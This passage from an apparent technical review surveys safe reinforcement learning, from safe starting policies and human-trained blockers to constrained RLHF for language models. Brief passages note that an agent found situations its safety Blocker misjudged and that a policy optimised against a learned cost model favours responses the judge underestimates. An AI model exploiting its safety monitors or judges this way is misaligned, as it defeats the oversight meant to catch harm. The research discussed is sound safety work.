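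Between real episodes, the policy trains in the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends when the starting policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the starting policy would earn from there. If a different route would earn 9 without a takeover and the starting policy would earn 6, training favours the different route. A bonus for uncertainty also leads the agent to take low-reward routes when their data would be useful. Ending episodes at the takeover turns the constrained problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no multiplier to adjust.

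#### What the theory requires

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs in the real environment keeps its expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers possible, that the true environment stays within the model's estimated uncertainty, and that the designer knows the maximum slopes of the dynamics, reward and cost. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

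The surcharge in the theorem is very large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with costs scaled to at most 1 and nine state coordinates, it equals the model's uncertainty times $396\beta/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics and $\beta$ converts the uncertainty into a confidence bound. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, an uncertainty of 0.01 adds about 40 to the cost of one step, which is more than the limit in the example above. An agent that followed the theorem literally would rarely leave its starting policy until its model was extremely accurate.

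The theorem on regret is also weaker in high dimensions. After $N$ episodes, regret is of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. For Matérn kernels, a standard family of smoothness assumptions, the best known bounds on $\Gamma$ grow roughly as $N^{n/(2\nu+n)}$, where $n$ is the number of state and action coordinates and $\nu$ is roughly the number of derivatives the dynamics must have. The regret bound therefore grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\nu$ is greater than $3n$. CPO's point robot has 11 coordinates, so its dynamics would need more than 33 derivatives. With fewer, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the average regret per episode ever shrinks.

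The starting policy is also assumed to stay within the limit while drawing its actions from a normal distribution truncated to the permitted range. It therefore has some chance of taking almost any action in any state. This ensures some overlap between its experience and what the best policy would do, which helps with the problem of unreachable regions. The assumption excludes tasks where a single wrong action is unacceptable.

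#### Simulated robots and a race car

The experiments use approximate versions of these quantities, so they test whether the idea works without the strict assumptions. Wendl and colleagues gave the same starting policy to SOOPER, SAILR, a Lagrangian method and CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost steps. On five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the starting policy had trained on, only SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task throughout learning. Its final return matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit.

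In another test, the starting policy came from 2 million recorded steps of the point robot's goal task in Safety Gym. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods. It also learned to swing up a pendulum on a cart from 64×64 camera images, with a model that used the features of a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels.

The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller chose an action 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward, and the reported costs stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that an agent can start from a cautious policy and improve on real hardware without exceeding its cost limit. The car was still reset to a new starting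 position after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

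## Where the first safe policy comes from, and whether its safety carries over

The case for exploring from a safe policy depends on four premises:

1. The designer can obtain a safe policy without unsafe trials in the real setting.
2. The policy is still safe when it first runs there.
3. It stays safe while the agent changes it to suit a new task.
4. It leaves the agent enough room to learn.

Any of these can fail on its own. A parked car is perfectly safe, for example, but it learns nothing about driving.

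### The circularity objection

One objection is that the argument is circular. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no model and no prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. If the safe policy came from reinforcement learning, some agent must already have had the accidents it is meant to prevent.

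The objection is right that knowledge of danger has to come from somewhere, but it need not come from this agent's own accidents in the real setting. The designer can also get it from a simulator, records of people doing the task, a person who watches over the agent, or practice in conditions where mistakes do less harm.

### Simulators and demonstrations

An agent can crash as often as it needs to in a simulator, but the resulting policy may be safe only if the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues think simulators are least likely to be accurate where safety matters most, in tasks that involve people. People change their strategy in response to the agent, and nobody knows how to simulate that reliably. If simulated pedestrians always wait at the kerb, a car learns that it needn't slow down, but real pedestrians may start walking out once they notice that cars stop for them.

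The first policy can be learned from demonstrations, without a simulator. A network that copies a careful driver doesn't need to have accidents to learn, and Saunders and colleagues expect it to begin much more safely than a random policy. They also warn that any difference between the network and the driver can be unsafe, and that later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous behaviour back. If the network makes the wrong choice on 1% of steps, about 63% of its 100-step episodes will contain at least one wrong choice. A mistake may also take the car somewhere the careful driver never went, and the recordings don't show what to do there.

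*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes DAgger, an imitation method that fills this gap by having an expert give the right action in the states the learner reaches. But the learner has to reach those states first. Recovery RL similarly needs examples of violations before it starts.

### A person who blocks the agent

Saunders and colleagues proposed a scheme called HIRL, in which a person prevents accidents early in training and a network then takes over that job. They tested it on three Atari games:

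1. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward.
2. A network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold to avoid missing any catastrophe, even if it then blocks some harmless actions.
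3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The Blocker keeps watching for as long as the agent runs.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

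These games suited the method because the agent could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. Many accidents have to be prevented earlier. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point often happens hundreds of frames before the point is lost. The person must also be able to react in time, which rules out fast tasks that can't be slowed down. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their version would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

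"Trial without Error" also reports on an agent that had human protection at first and only penalties afterwards. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent still caused catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this was because it forgot why to avoid the forbidden zone. Once it stayed out, its recent data no longer included the penalties for entering, and it had to go back in to relearn. Even after the early supervision, the policy was safe only when combined with the Blocker.

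Later systems also use a combination like this. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from demonstrations. The agent also learns from that policy's actions. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, but even this recent system needs a person to supervise it as a safety backup.

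### Looser limits during training

Sometimes the agent can practise where violations matter less. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) compare this to training rescue workers, who may survive only three minutes in freezing water but can practise for 15 minutes in warmer water. Their method, CLiC, starts with the looser limit and tightens it until it matches the limit for deployment. Halfway through training, the workers' limit would be 9 minutes if it fell linearly, 7.5 on the exponential schedule and 11.5 on the cosine schedule. Another version adjusts the limit according to how the agent is doing.

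One of their examples shows that a safe policy may leave too little room to learn even when it is well within the limit. In a small grid world, the agent must cross a river at least five tiles wide to reach its goal, and may step on at most five river tiles. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both learned to stay at the start, which is safe and uses none of the five-tile budget. But the agent can cross within the budget only by going straight, and an agent that is still exploring will probably wander. With any of the three fixed schedules, both algorithms found the crossing.

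Mixing the crossing in gradually would keep every policy feasible, but the agent has to find a crossing first. Looser limits help it find one, though they can also lead it to the wrong one. Shperberg and colleagues describe a second river, with a limit of one tile, where relaxed exploration might do harm, presumably because the agent could learn a short crossing that the final limit forbids.

On Safety Gym, they report significantly higher returns in deployment than from training under the strict limit throughout. They also bound the total cost of training with CPO. If the limit falls linearly from $d_t$ to $d_d$ over $B$ episodes, the total is at most

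$$\frac{B\,(d_t + d_d)}{2} + \text{the sum of CPO's worst-case errors}.$$

Lowering the limit from 50 to 25 over 1,000 episodes gives a first term of 37,500, compared with 25,000 for a constant limit of 25. The error terms can be far larger, since each is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$ at CPO's usual settings. The bound also holds only if every update has a feasible step, and tightening the limit too quickly can leave CPO without one. The bound therefore helps little in deciding whether this training is safe enough for a real robot. CLiC makes most sense in a simulator, or where the extra violations are clearly acceptable.

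### From a simplified model to the full system

A policy that was safe in training can fail as soon as it runs on the real machine. Training for reward tends to use up any safety margin that isn't needed in the model. If the modelled vehicle brakes instantly, the agent learns to brake at the last moment. If the real brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second goes 20 centimetres too far.

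Rabiei and colleagues trained a quadrotor on a model that could tilt instantly. They point out that such errors matter more for a strict requirement than for a limit on total cost. Two steps outside the permitted region add 2 to the episode's cost, which may be tolerable under a limit of 25 but is a failure if the vehicle must never leave.

In their proof, the tilt error is the difference between the requested and the actual tilt. At each step, it changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity by at most a constant times its size. The probability of staying safe can't fall by more than the sum of these changes over the flight. For example, a change of 0.0005 per step over 100 steps lowers it by at most 5 percentage points. A good controller keeps the sum small by shrinking each tilt error before the next step.

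A designer can compensate by training to a stricter limit, unless the transfer can add more risk than the designer accepts. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure. If the transfer can add 4 percentage points, the policy must fail at most 1% of the time on the simplified model. If the transfer can add 6, no training limit is strict enough to give the guarantee, and the designer needs a better controller or a policy that changes its commands more gently.

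The guarantee doesn't cover the tilt itself. A vehicle could stay in the permitted region while tilting further than its designer considers safe.

### New limits and new tasks

Even a policy that is safe on the real machine may not stay safe when its task or safety requirements change. Ray and colleagues proposed two problems for studying this. The first is how quickly an agent adapts when theiterated task stays the same but the safety requirements change, such as when it moves from a lightly cluttered Safety Gym room to a heavily cluttered one. In the second, the requirements stay the same but the agent may forget how to be safe while it learns a new task.

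#### Reusing old policies

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) handles both kinds of change, as long as the environment itself works as before. Successor features are the expected discounted totals of certain features, such as deliveries and collisions, under a given policy. If reward and cost are weighted sums of these features, the agent can work out how well an old policy would do on a new task without running it.

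Suppose the delivery vehicle has learned two policies, and a new task pays 1 for every parcel and every letter, with a limit of 0.3 collisions:

| Old policy | Parcels | Letters | Collisions | Return on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast round | 8 | 1 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Careful round | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 8 |

The fast round earns more reward but exceeds the limit. The two rounds are equally good when the penalty is 3.33 per collision. The method, SFT-CoP, estimates this penalty from the old policies with the usual Lagrangian update. (The published update uses the return where the safety measure should be, which looks like a misprint.) In each state, SFT-CoP then takes the action with the highest penalised value under any of the old policies.

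Feng and colleagues bound how far the resulting penalised value can fall below the best possible. The bound grows with the difference between the old and new tasks, errors in the stored values and the error in the estimated penalty weight. But as with the two roads, a good penalised value doesn't ensure safety, because the two rounds tie at exactly 3.33. To estimate the penalty weight, Feng and colleagues also assume that some mixture of the old policies is feasible on the new task.

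The researchers tested SFT-CoP in a grid of four rooms with traps, on a simulated two-joint arm and in a customised Safety Gym room. The arm had four training goals and eight test goals. SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures of the five methods compared, and it outperformed CPO, which learned without transfer. It still failed sometimes because it explored while learning. In the four-room grid, estimating the weight on the safety constraint led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The method works only with discrete actions, so the researchers divided the continuous controls into a limited set of actions.

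#### A safe guide for a new task

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train an agent called the guide to explore safely before the task is known. The guide learns in a controlled environment, such as a laboratory, where unsafe behaviour is acceptable, and it receives a safety signal but no reward. Once the task is known, safety violations are no longer allowed, and the guide helps choose the actions of a second agent, the student. The student stays close to the guide's behaviour while its own is unreliable, and the guide's influence fades as the student learns.

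Yang and colleagues report that the transfer was safe and that the student learned its task faster. The guide trains without a reward, so it isn't tied to a particular task and suits cases where only the task changes. But the laboratory must have the same dangers as the real setting, because a guide trained without stairs, for example, won't teach the student to avoid them.

#### Forgetting safety

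In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when conditions keep changing. In two of their three benchmarks, a running robot (HalfCheetah or Ant) loses and regains legs every million steps, while its speed limit stays the same. In the third, a robot arm turns off a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with 2 million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

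They ran each method five times and told the agents when the task changed. Forgetting is the share of earlier progress in reward that the agent had lost when it returned to a task. Costs are totals per task, and the two cost columns use different scales:

| Method | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24% | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 59% | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
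| PPO-Lagrangian | 28% | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO with PID | 24% | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 24% | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 18% | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

The forgetting column measures lost reward, so it doesn't show whether the agents forgot how to behave safely. The running tasks are also a poor test of this, because a robot that has forgotten how to run will stay under the speed limit anyway.

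The arm experiment provides better evidence. When the task changed from the tap to the button, the arm trained with CPO began knocking the mug much more often, although the rule about the mug was the same. Knocks jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, which it had already trained on, so unfamiliar movements alone probably don't explain the increase. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes.

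Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard way to reduce forgetting. After each task, it estimates the importance $F_i$ of every network weight and then adds the penalty

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the weight's value at the end of that task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights therefore change less. On its own, EWC preserves whatever the agent learned, including unsafe habits. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. It avoided CPO's jump in cost, but completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

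This may be the usual problem with fixed penalties. The running robots incur a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, while the arm incurs a cost of 90 for each step a mug lies on its side. The same multiplier turns these into penalties of 5 and 450, so the arm may do best by hardly moving. The arm's costs also varied widely, and CPO's standard deviation was larger than its average, so small differences in that column mean little.

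Two variations failed to keep the agents safe. One protected weights less if they mattered mainly in high-cost situations. On HalfCheetah, this gave a cost of 6,294, almost as high as with EWC alone. The other added the cost to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its results match those of EWC alone to the last digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it is more likely that the recorded costs entered the loss as constants and so had no effect on the weights.

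### What would certify a starting policy

A designer needs evidence about the exact policy that will run, in the conditions where it will run. If the requirement is that accidents be rare, $n$ episodes without an accident show, at 95% confidence, that the accident rate is at most about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 accident-free episodes, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

Checking that a policy meets a limit on average cost can take far more episodes. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy averages 20 and a 1,000-step episode can cost anything up to 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing else about the costs, requires about 60,000 episodes. If the costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, 11 episodes are enough. But a policy that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 500 in the rest averages twice the limit, and it has a 31% chance of incurring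 no cost in 11 episodes.

Simulated episodes are much easier to collect, and they can count as evidence if the designer can bound the error from the transfer. For the quadrotor, this means measuring how well the controller follows commands on the real vehicle and how sharply the policy changes those commands. If the permitted failure rate is 5% and the transfer can add up to 4 percentage points, about 300 simulated flights without a failure would show that the policy stays within the remaining 1%. The designer would then use the real flights to check the assumptions behind the bound.

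Testing on the real machine brings back some of the circularity, because an untested policy may be unsafe to test. A person who can take over reduces the danger, provided the designer counts every intervention as a failure of the policy.

Test results apply only to the policy that was tested, and the first learning update changes that policy. A separate safeguard that stays fixed is easier to certify, but it has to work for policies that don't exist yet. Saunders and colleagues tested this in Pong by pairing the Blocker with an agent that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped it every time. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

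## Constraints learned from human judgement and used on language models

The methods so far take the cost function as given. If it leaves out some kind of harm, an agent can stay within its limit and still cause that harm. Ray and colleagues (2019) discussed the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. A badly specified reward function can make an agent unsafe, and a constrained agent needs a cost function as well. Writing a cost function is hard even for familiar tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the right constraints depend on traffic, road conditions and weather.

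Ray and colleagues replied that designers don't have to write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn rewards from human data can also learn costs. They considered this straightforward. They also conjectured that separating prohibitions from the task would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents would meet them more robustly. They reasoned that algorithms usually need less data when they exploit a problem's structure, such as the division into "do"s and "don't"s. Their experiments used the costs built into Safety Gym and didn't test these conjectures.

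### Why a limit can transfer when a penalty can't

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest theoretical support for the conjecture about transfer. It compares constraint learning with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make an expert's observed behaviour optimal.

Suppose a careful driver faces the two roads and takes the fast one on 30% of trips. Any reward that explains this behaviour must make the two roads equally good, so always taking the fast road is also optimal, as it was with the fixed penalty of 6. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some constrained problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return makes a policy that violates the constraints optimal.

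A shared penalty doesn't help. Suppose a second driver has the same limit but earns 8 on the fast road instead of 10. This driver also takes the fast road on 30% of trips. A limit of 0.3 explains both drivers' behaviour, but the penalty would have to be 6 for the first driver and 4 for the second.

CoCoRL uses demonstrations from several safe experts whose rewards may differ. It measures each expert's expected totals of certain features and lets the new agent match any weighted average of those totals, which always satisfies the constraints. If one expert takes the fast road on 5% of trips and another on 25%, the agent may choose any share in between, but not 30%, because the limit could be 25%.

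In small grid worlds and a driving simulation, the learned constraints transferred safely to new tasks and environments, while inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies. The agent stays safe with any number of safe demonstrations, but it may need a great many to reach the best return when there are many features. The number the theorem requires depends on how many corners the true safe set has, which grows roughly as the number of limits raised to the power of half the number of features. If we treat that growth as exact, 20 limits and four features require about 72,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence, and increasing the features to ten raises the requirement to over a billion.

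Other researchers have tested whether learned constraints transfer between robots and objects. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes a cost function learned for a four-legged ant and reuses it for an ant with two disabled legs and for a point robot with a different reward. The method did much better than two earlier ones and slightly better than a third. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a robot that learned to carry a tray safely and then did the same with a T-shaped object it hadn't seen. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) proves conditions under which a learned constraint keeps an agent safe on unseen tasks, but does not account for errors caused by limited data.

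These results support the idea that prohibitions can transfer, but there is less evidence that they transfer better than rewards do. Besides the comparison by Lindner and colleagues, *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a learned reward could incorporate the constraint and so simplify the learning problem. It reports a trade-off between simplicity and how well the result generalises.

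### Learning a cost from one label per run

People may find it easier to judge a whole run as safe or unsafe than to put a cost on every step. The method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* learns costs from such judgements but must be given the cost limit. In *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), the agent gets only a safe or unsafe label for each run or part of a run, not the cost function, the cost limit or the number of constraints.

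TraCeS trains a network to estimate the probability that a run is still safe after each step. A step's score is the ratio of the new probability to the previous one. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the step scores 0.5, and a step that leaves the probability unchanged scores 1. The scores multiply to give the probability for the whole run, so their logarithms add. PPO-Lagrangian can therefore use minus the logarithm of each score as an ordinary cost.

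Low and Kumar want at least 90% of runs to be safe, so they limit the expected total of this new cost to $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. The logarithm makes this limit stricter than the 90% target. If the network gives unsafe runs a probability of 0.01 and safe runs a probability of 1, each unsafe run has a cost of 4.6, and only 2.3% of runs may be unsafe when costs are not discounted.

TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated control tasks with a true cost limit of 25, which the agent wasn't given. The table compares it with PPO-Lagrangian, which was given both the cost and the limit. The numbers in brackets are average costs over eight training runs.

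| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TraCeS | Labelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 43.2 (16.2) | 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 17.4 (11.3) | 4,005 |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 2,885 (19.5) | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,372 (22.4) | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,611 (17.1) | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,211 (24.1) | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks. On five of the six tasks shown, not knowing the cost reduced the return by 5% to 21%. A simpler model that estimated a cost for each step and a single limit did worse, with an average cost of 284 on Hopper. One difficulty is that adding the same constant to the limit and to a run's total cost leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so the labels don't determine either number.

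This is good evidence that an agent can learn a usable constraint from sparse labels, but a script produced the labels by checking the true cost, whereas people make mistakes and disagree. Low and Kumar also trained the network on labelled recordings until it was about 95% accurate before the agent started learning, so someone must first collect unsafe runs. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tries to avoid this, with a collision constraint for a quadcopter and a swimming robot. Low and Kumar aimed for 90% of runs to be safe, but their main results give only average costs.

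### Safe RLHF

Learned costs have been used most in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds the next fragment of text, and an episode is one response.

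A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A detailed answer to a question about how to commit a crime may be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore used separate judgements. Annotators labelled each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

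The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C$. Rankings alone would determine only the differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit them equally well. A limit on cost also needs a fixed zero point, which the safety labels provide by training the model so that $1/(1+e^{-C})$ estimates the probability that a response is harmful. A cost of 0 then means an estimated probability of 50%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

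Dai and colleagues first wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily ensure this, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] \le d,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the model's response. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it. Unlike a count of collisions, this cost can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 80% of responses cost −5 and 20% cost 5, the average is −3 and the model meets the limit, although one response in five is harmful.

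Each round went like this:

1. Collect prompts. From the second round on, these included prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt with the latest model, and have annotators judge them.
3. Train new reward and cost models on these judgements.
4. Train the language model with PPO and the multiplier.

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, which has about 7 billion weights and already follows instructions. After three rounds, annotators judged 2.45% of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08% at the start. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, they would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

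The fall in harmful responses reflects new data and new prompts as well as the constraint, so the comparison with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of the multiplier. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged this comparison, so the result is weaker evidence than the human ratings.

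### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work aims to supply the theory that Safe RLHF lacked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method with a high-confidence guarantee. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that need no reward model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the last policy converges, which ordinary multiplier methods can't guarantee. The proof assumes that the algorithm can choose any distribution over responses, and the paper notes that a large neural network may be unable to reach the exact optimum.

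Other papers try to simplify constrained training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for the memory and computation it needs to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

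#### A multiplier with no effect

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) shows that this division interferes with Lagrange multipliers.

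Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have estimated probabilities of harm of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is one minus this probability. Without a multiplier, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, which GRPO standardises to +1 and −1. A multiplier of 4 on the probability of harm lowers the rewards to 0 and −2, which GRPO again standardises to +1 and −1. The multiplier can keep rising without affecting what the model learns from this prompt. If the algorithm instead standardises reward and cost separately and then combines them, the two responses get +5 and −5. Girgis and de Schaetzen report that, with this change, agents kept to their constraints better in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with equal or better task performance.

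#### A judge that is wrong on average

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) combined this correction with another. He trained a 2-billion-weight model that reads images and text under two limits: it should help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. A separate 4-billion-weight model estimated both rates.

This scorer was good at ranking responses by harmfulness but overstated refusals by 16 percentage points. The model would have needed an impossible true refusal rate of −6% to bring the estimated rate down to 10%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, although the model refused only about 2% of legitimate requests, and this pressure worked against the limit on harm. Understating harm would be more dangerous, because a scorer that understates it by 5 points allows a true rate of 15% under a limit of 10%.

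Han corrected the scorer's level with labels from a stronger language model, and kept its original scores for comparing responses within a group. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

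The harm figures come from 1,037 adversarial prompts that Han kept out of training. The refusal figures come from only 100 requests that look risky but aren't. The model refused at most 2% of 400 legitimate requests, and its score on a general test didn't change. So the constraint nearly halved the harm and slightly increased refusals.

Tighter limits led to less harm, but the harm rates on new prompts didn't match the limits. With limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, the rates were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The limit applies to the estimated rate on the training prompts, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate on other prompts. The model that supplied the correction labels also judged the final results. Correcting with another model's labels gave similar results, and a human audit supported the original model's judgements.

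### What this shows about dimension

Safe RLHF's policy has nearly 800,000 times as many weights as CPO's humanoid policy, which is strong evidence that constrained learning can work with large policies. A multiplier method needs one extra number per constraint, whatever the size of the network.

The learning problem may be easier than one would expect from the number of weights. Before Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's responses were already split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. Training had to make the model produce harmless responses more often, whereas Safety Gym's four-legged robot had to learn to walk. Han relied on this kind of variation, keeping only the 130 of 598 candidate prompts on which the original model sometimes gave a harmful response and sometimes didn't, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of equally good responses. He also trained only small, low-rank adjustments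 to the model's weights. Writing a response also involves no uncertain physics, since the next state is the old text plus the new fragment.

The judge's quality probably limits results more than the policy's size does. In the last round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Training can make its errors worse, because a policy optimised for low predicted cost will favour responses whose cost the judge underestimates, much as Gao and colleagues explained for robots. Han found that his scorer's bias on harm changed as the policy changed, so a correction that fits an early policy may not fit a later one. Reusing a judge also spreads its errors. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a 70-million-weight model with Safe RLHF's published cost model, which is about a hundred times larger.

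### Staying near the original model

Most of these methods also penalise the language model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one it started from. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This uses the same divergence as CPO's trust region but does something different. A trust region limits each update and moves along with the policy, so many small steps can take the policy anywhere. The reference model stays where it is, so the penalty limits the total distance.

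If the price of cost is $\nu$, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R - \nu C}{\beta}\right).$$

FOCOPS uses the same formula, with the latest policy in place of the reference. In the earlier FOCOPS example, with a Lagrange multiplier of 5 and $\beta = 2$, the vehicle's share of fast trips starts at 10% and the first target is 15.5% under both methods. FOCOPS starts its next update from 15.5%, so the target rises to 23%, and then to 33% in the update after that. With a fixed reference, the target remains 15.5% however long training continues.

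The penalty also removes the tie between the two roads. With a multiplier of about 3.3, the only optimal policy takes the fast road on exactly 30% of trips.

The trust region keeps estimates made from the current data reliable. The reference penalty keeps the model's responses similar to those the reward and cost models were trained on, which should make those models' mistakes harder to exploit. Safe RLHF used both. PPO's clipping limited each update, while the reference model stayed fixed for a round and was then replaced by that round's final model.

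Staying near the reference policy does not guarantee safety, because the reference may itself be unsafe. More than half of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful, so in the first round the penalty for moving away from the reference made the constraint harder to satisfy. If the vehicle's reference policy took the fast route on 53% of trips, the multiplier on the constraint would have to rise to about 7.9 to bring that share down to 30%.

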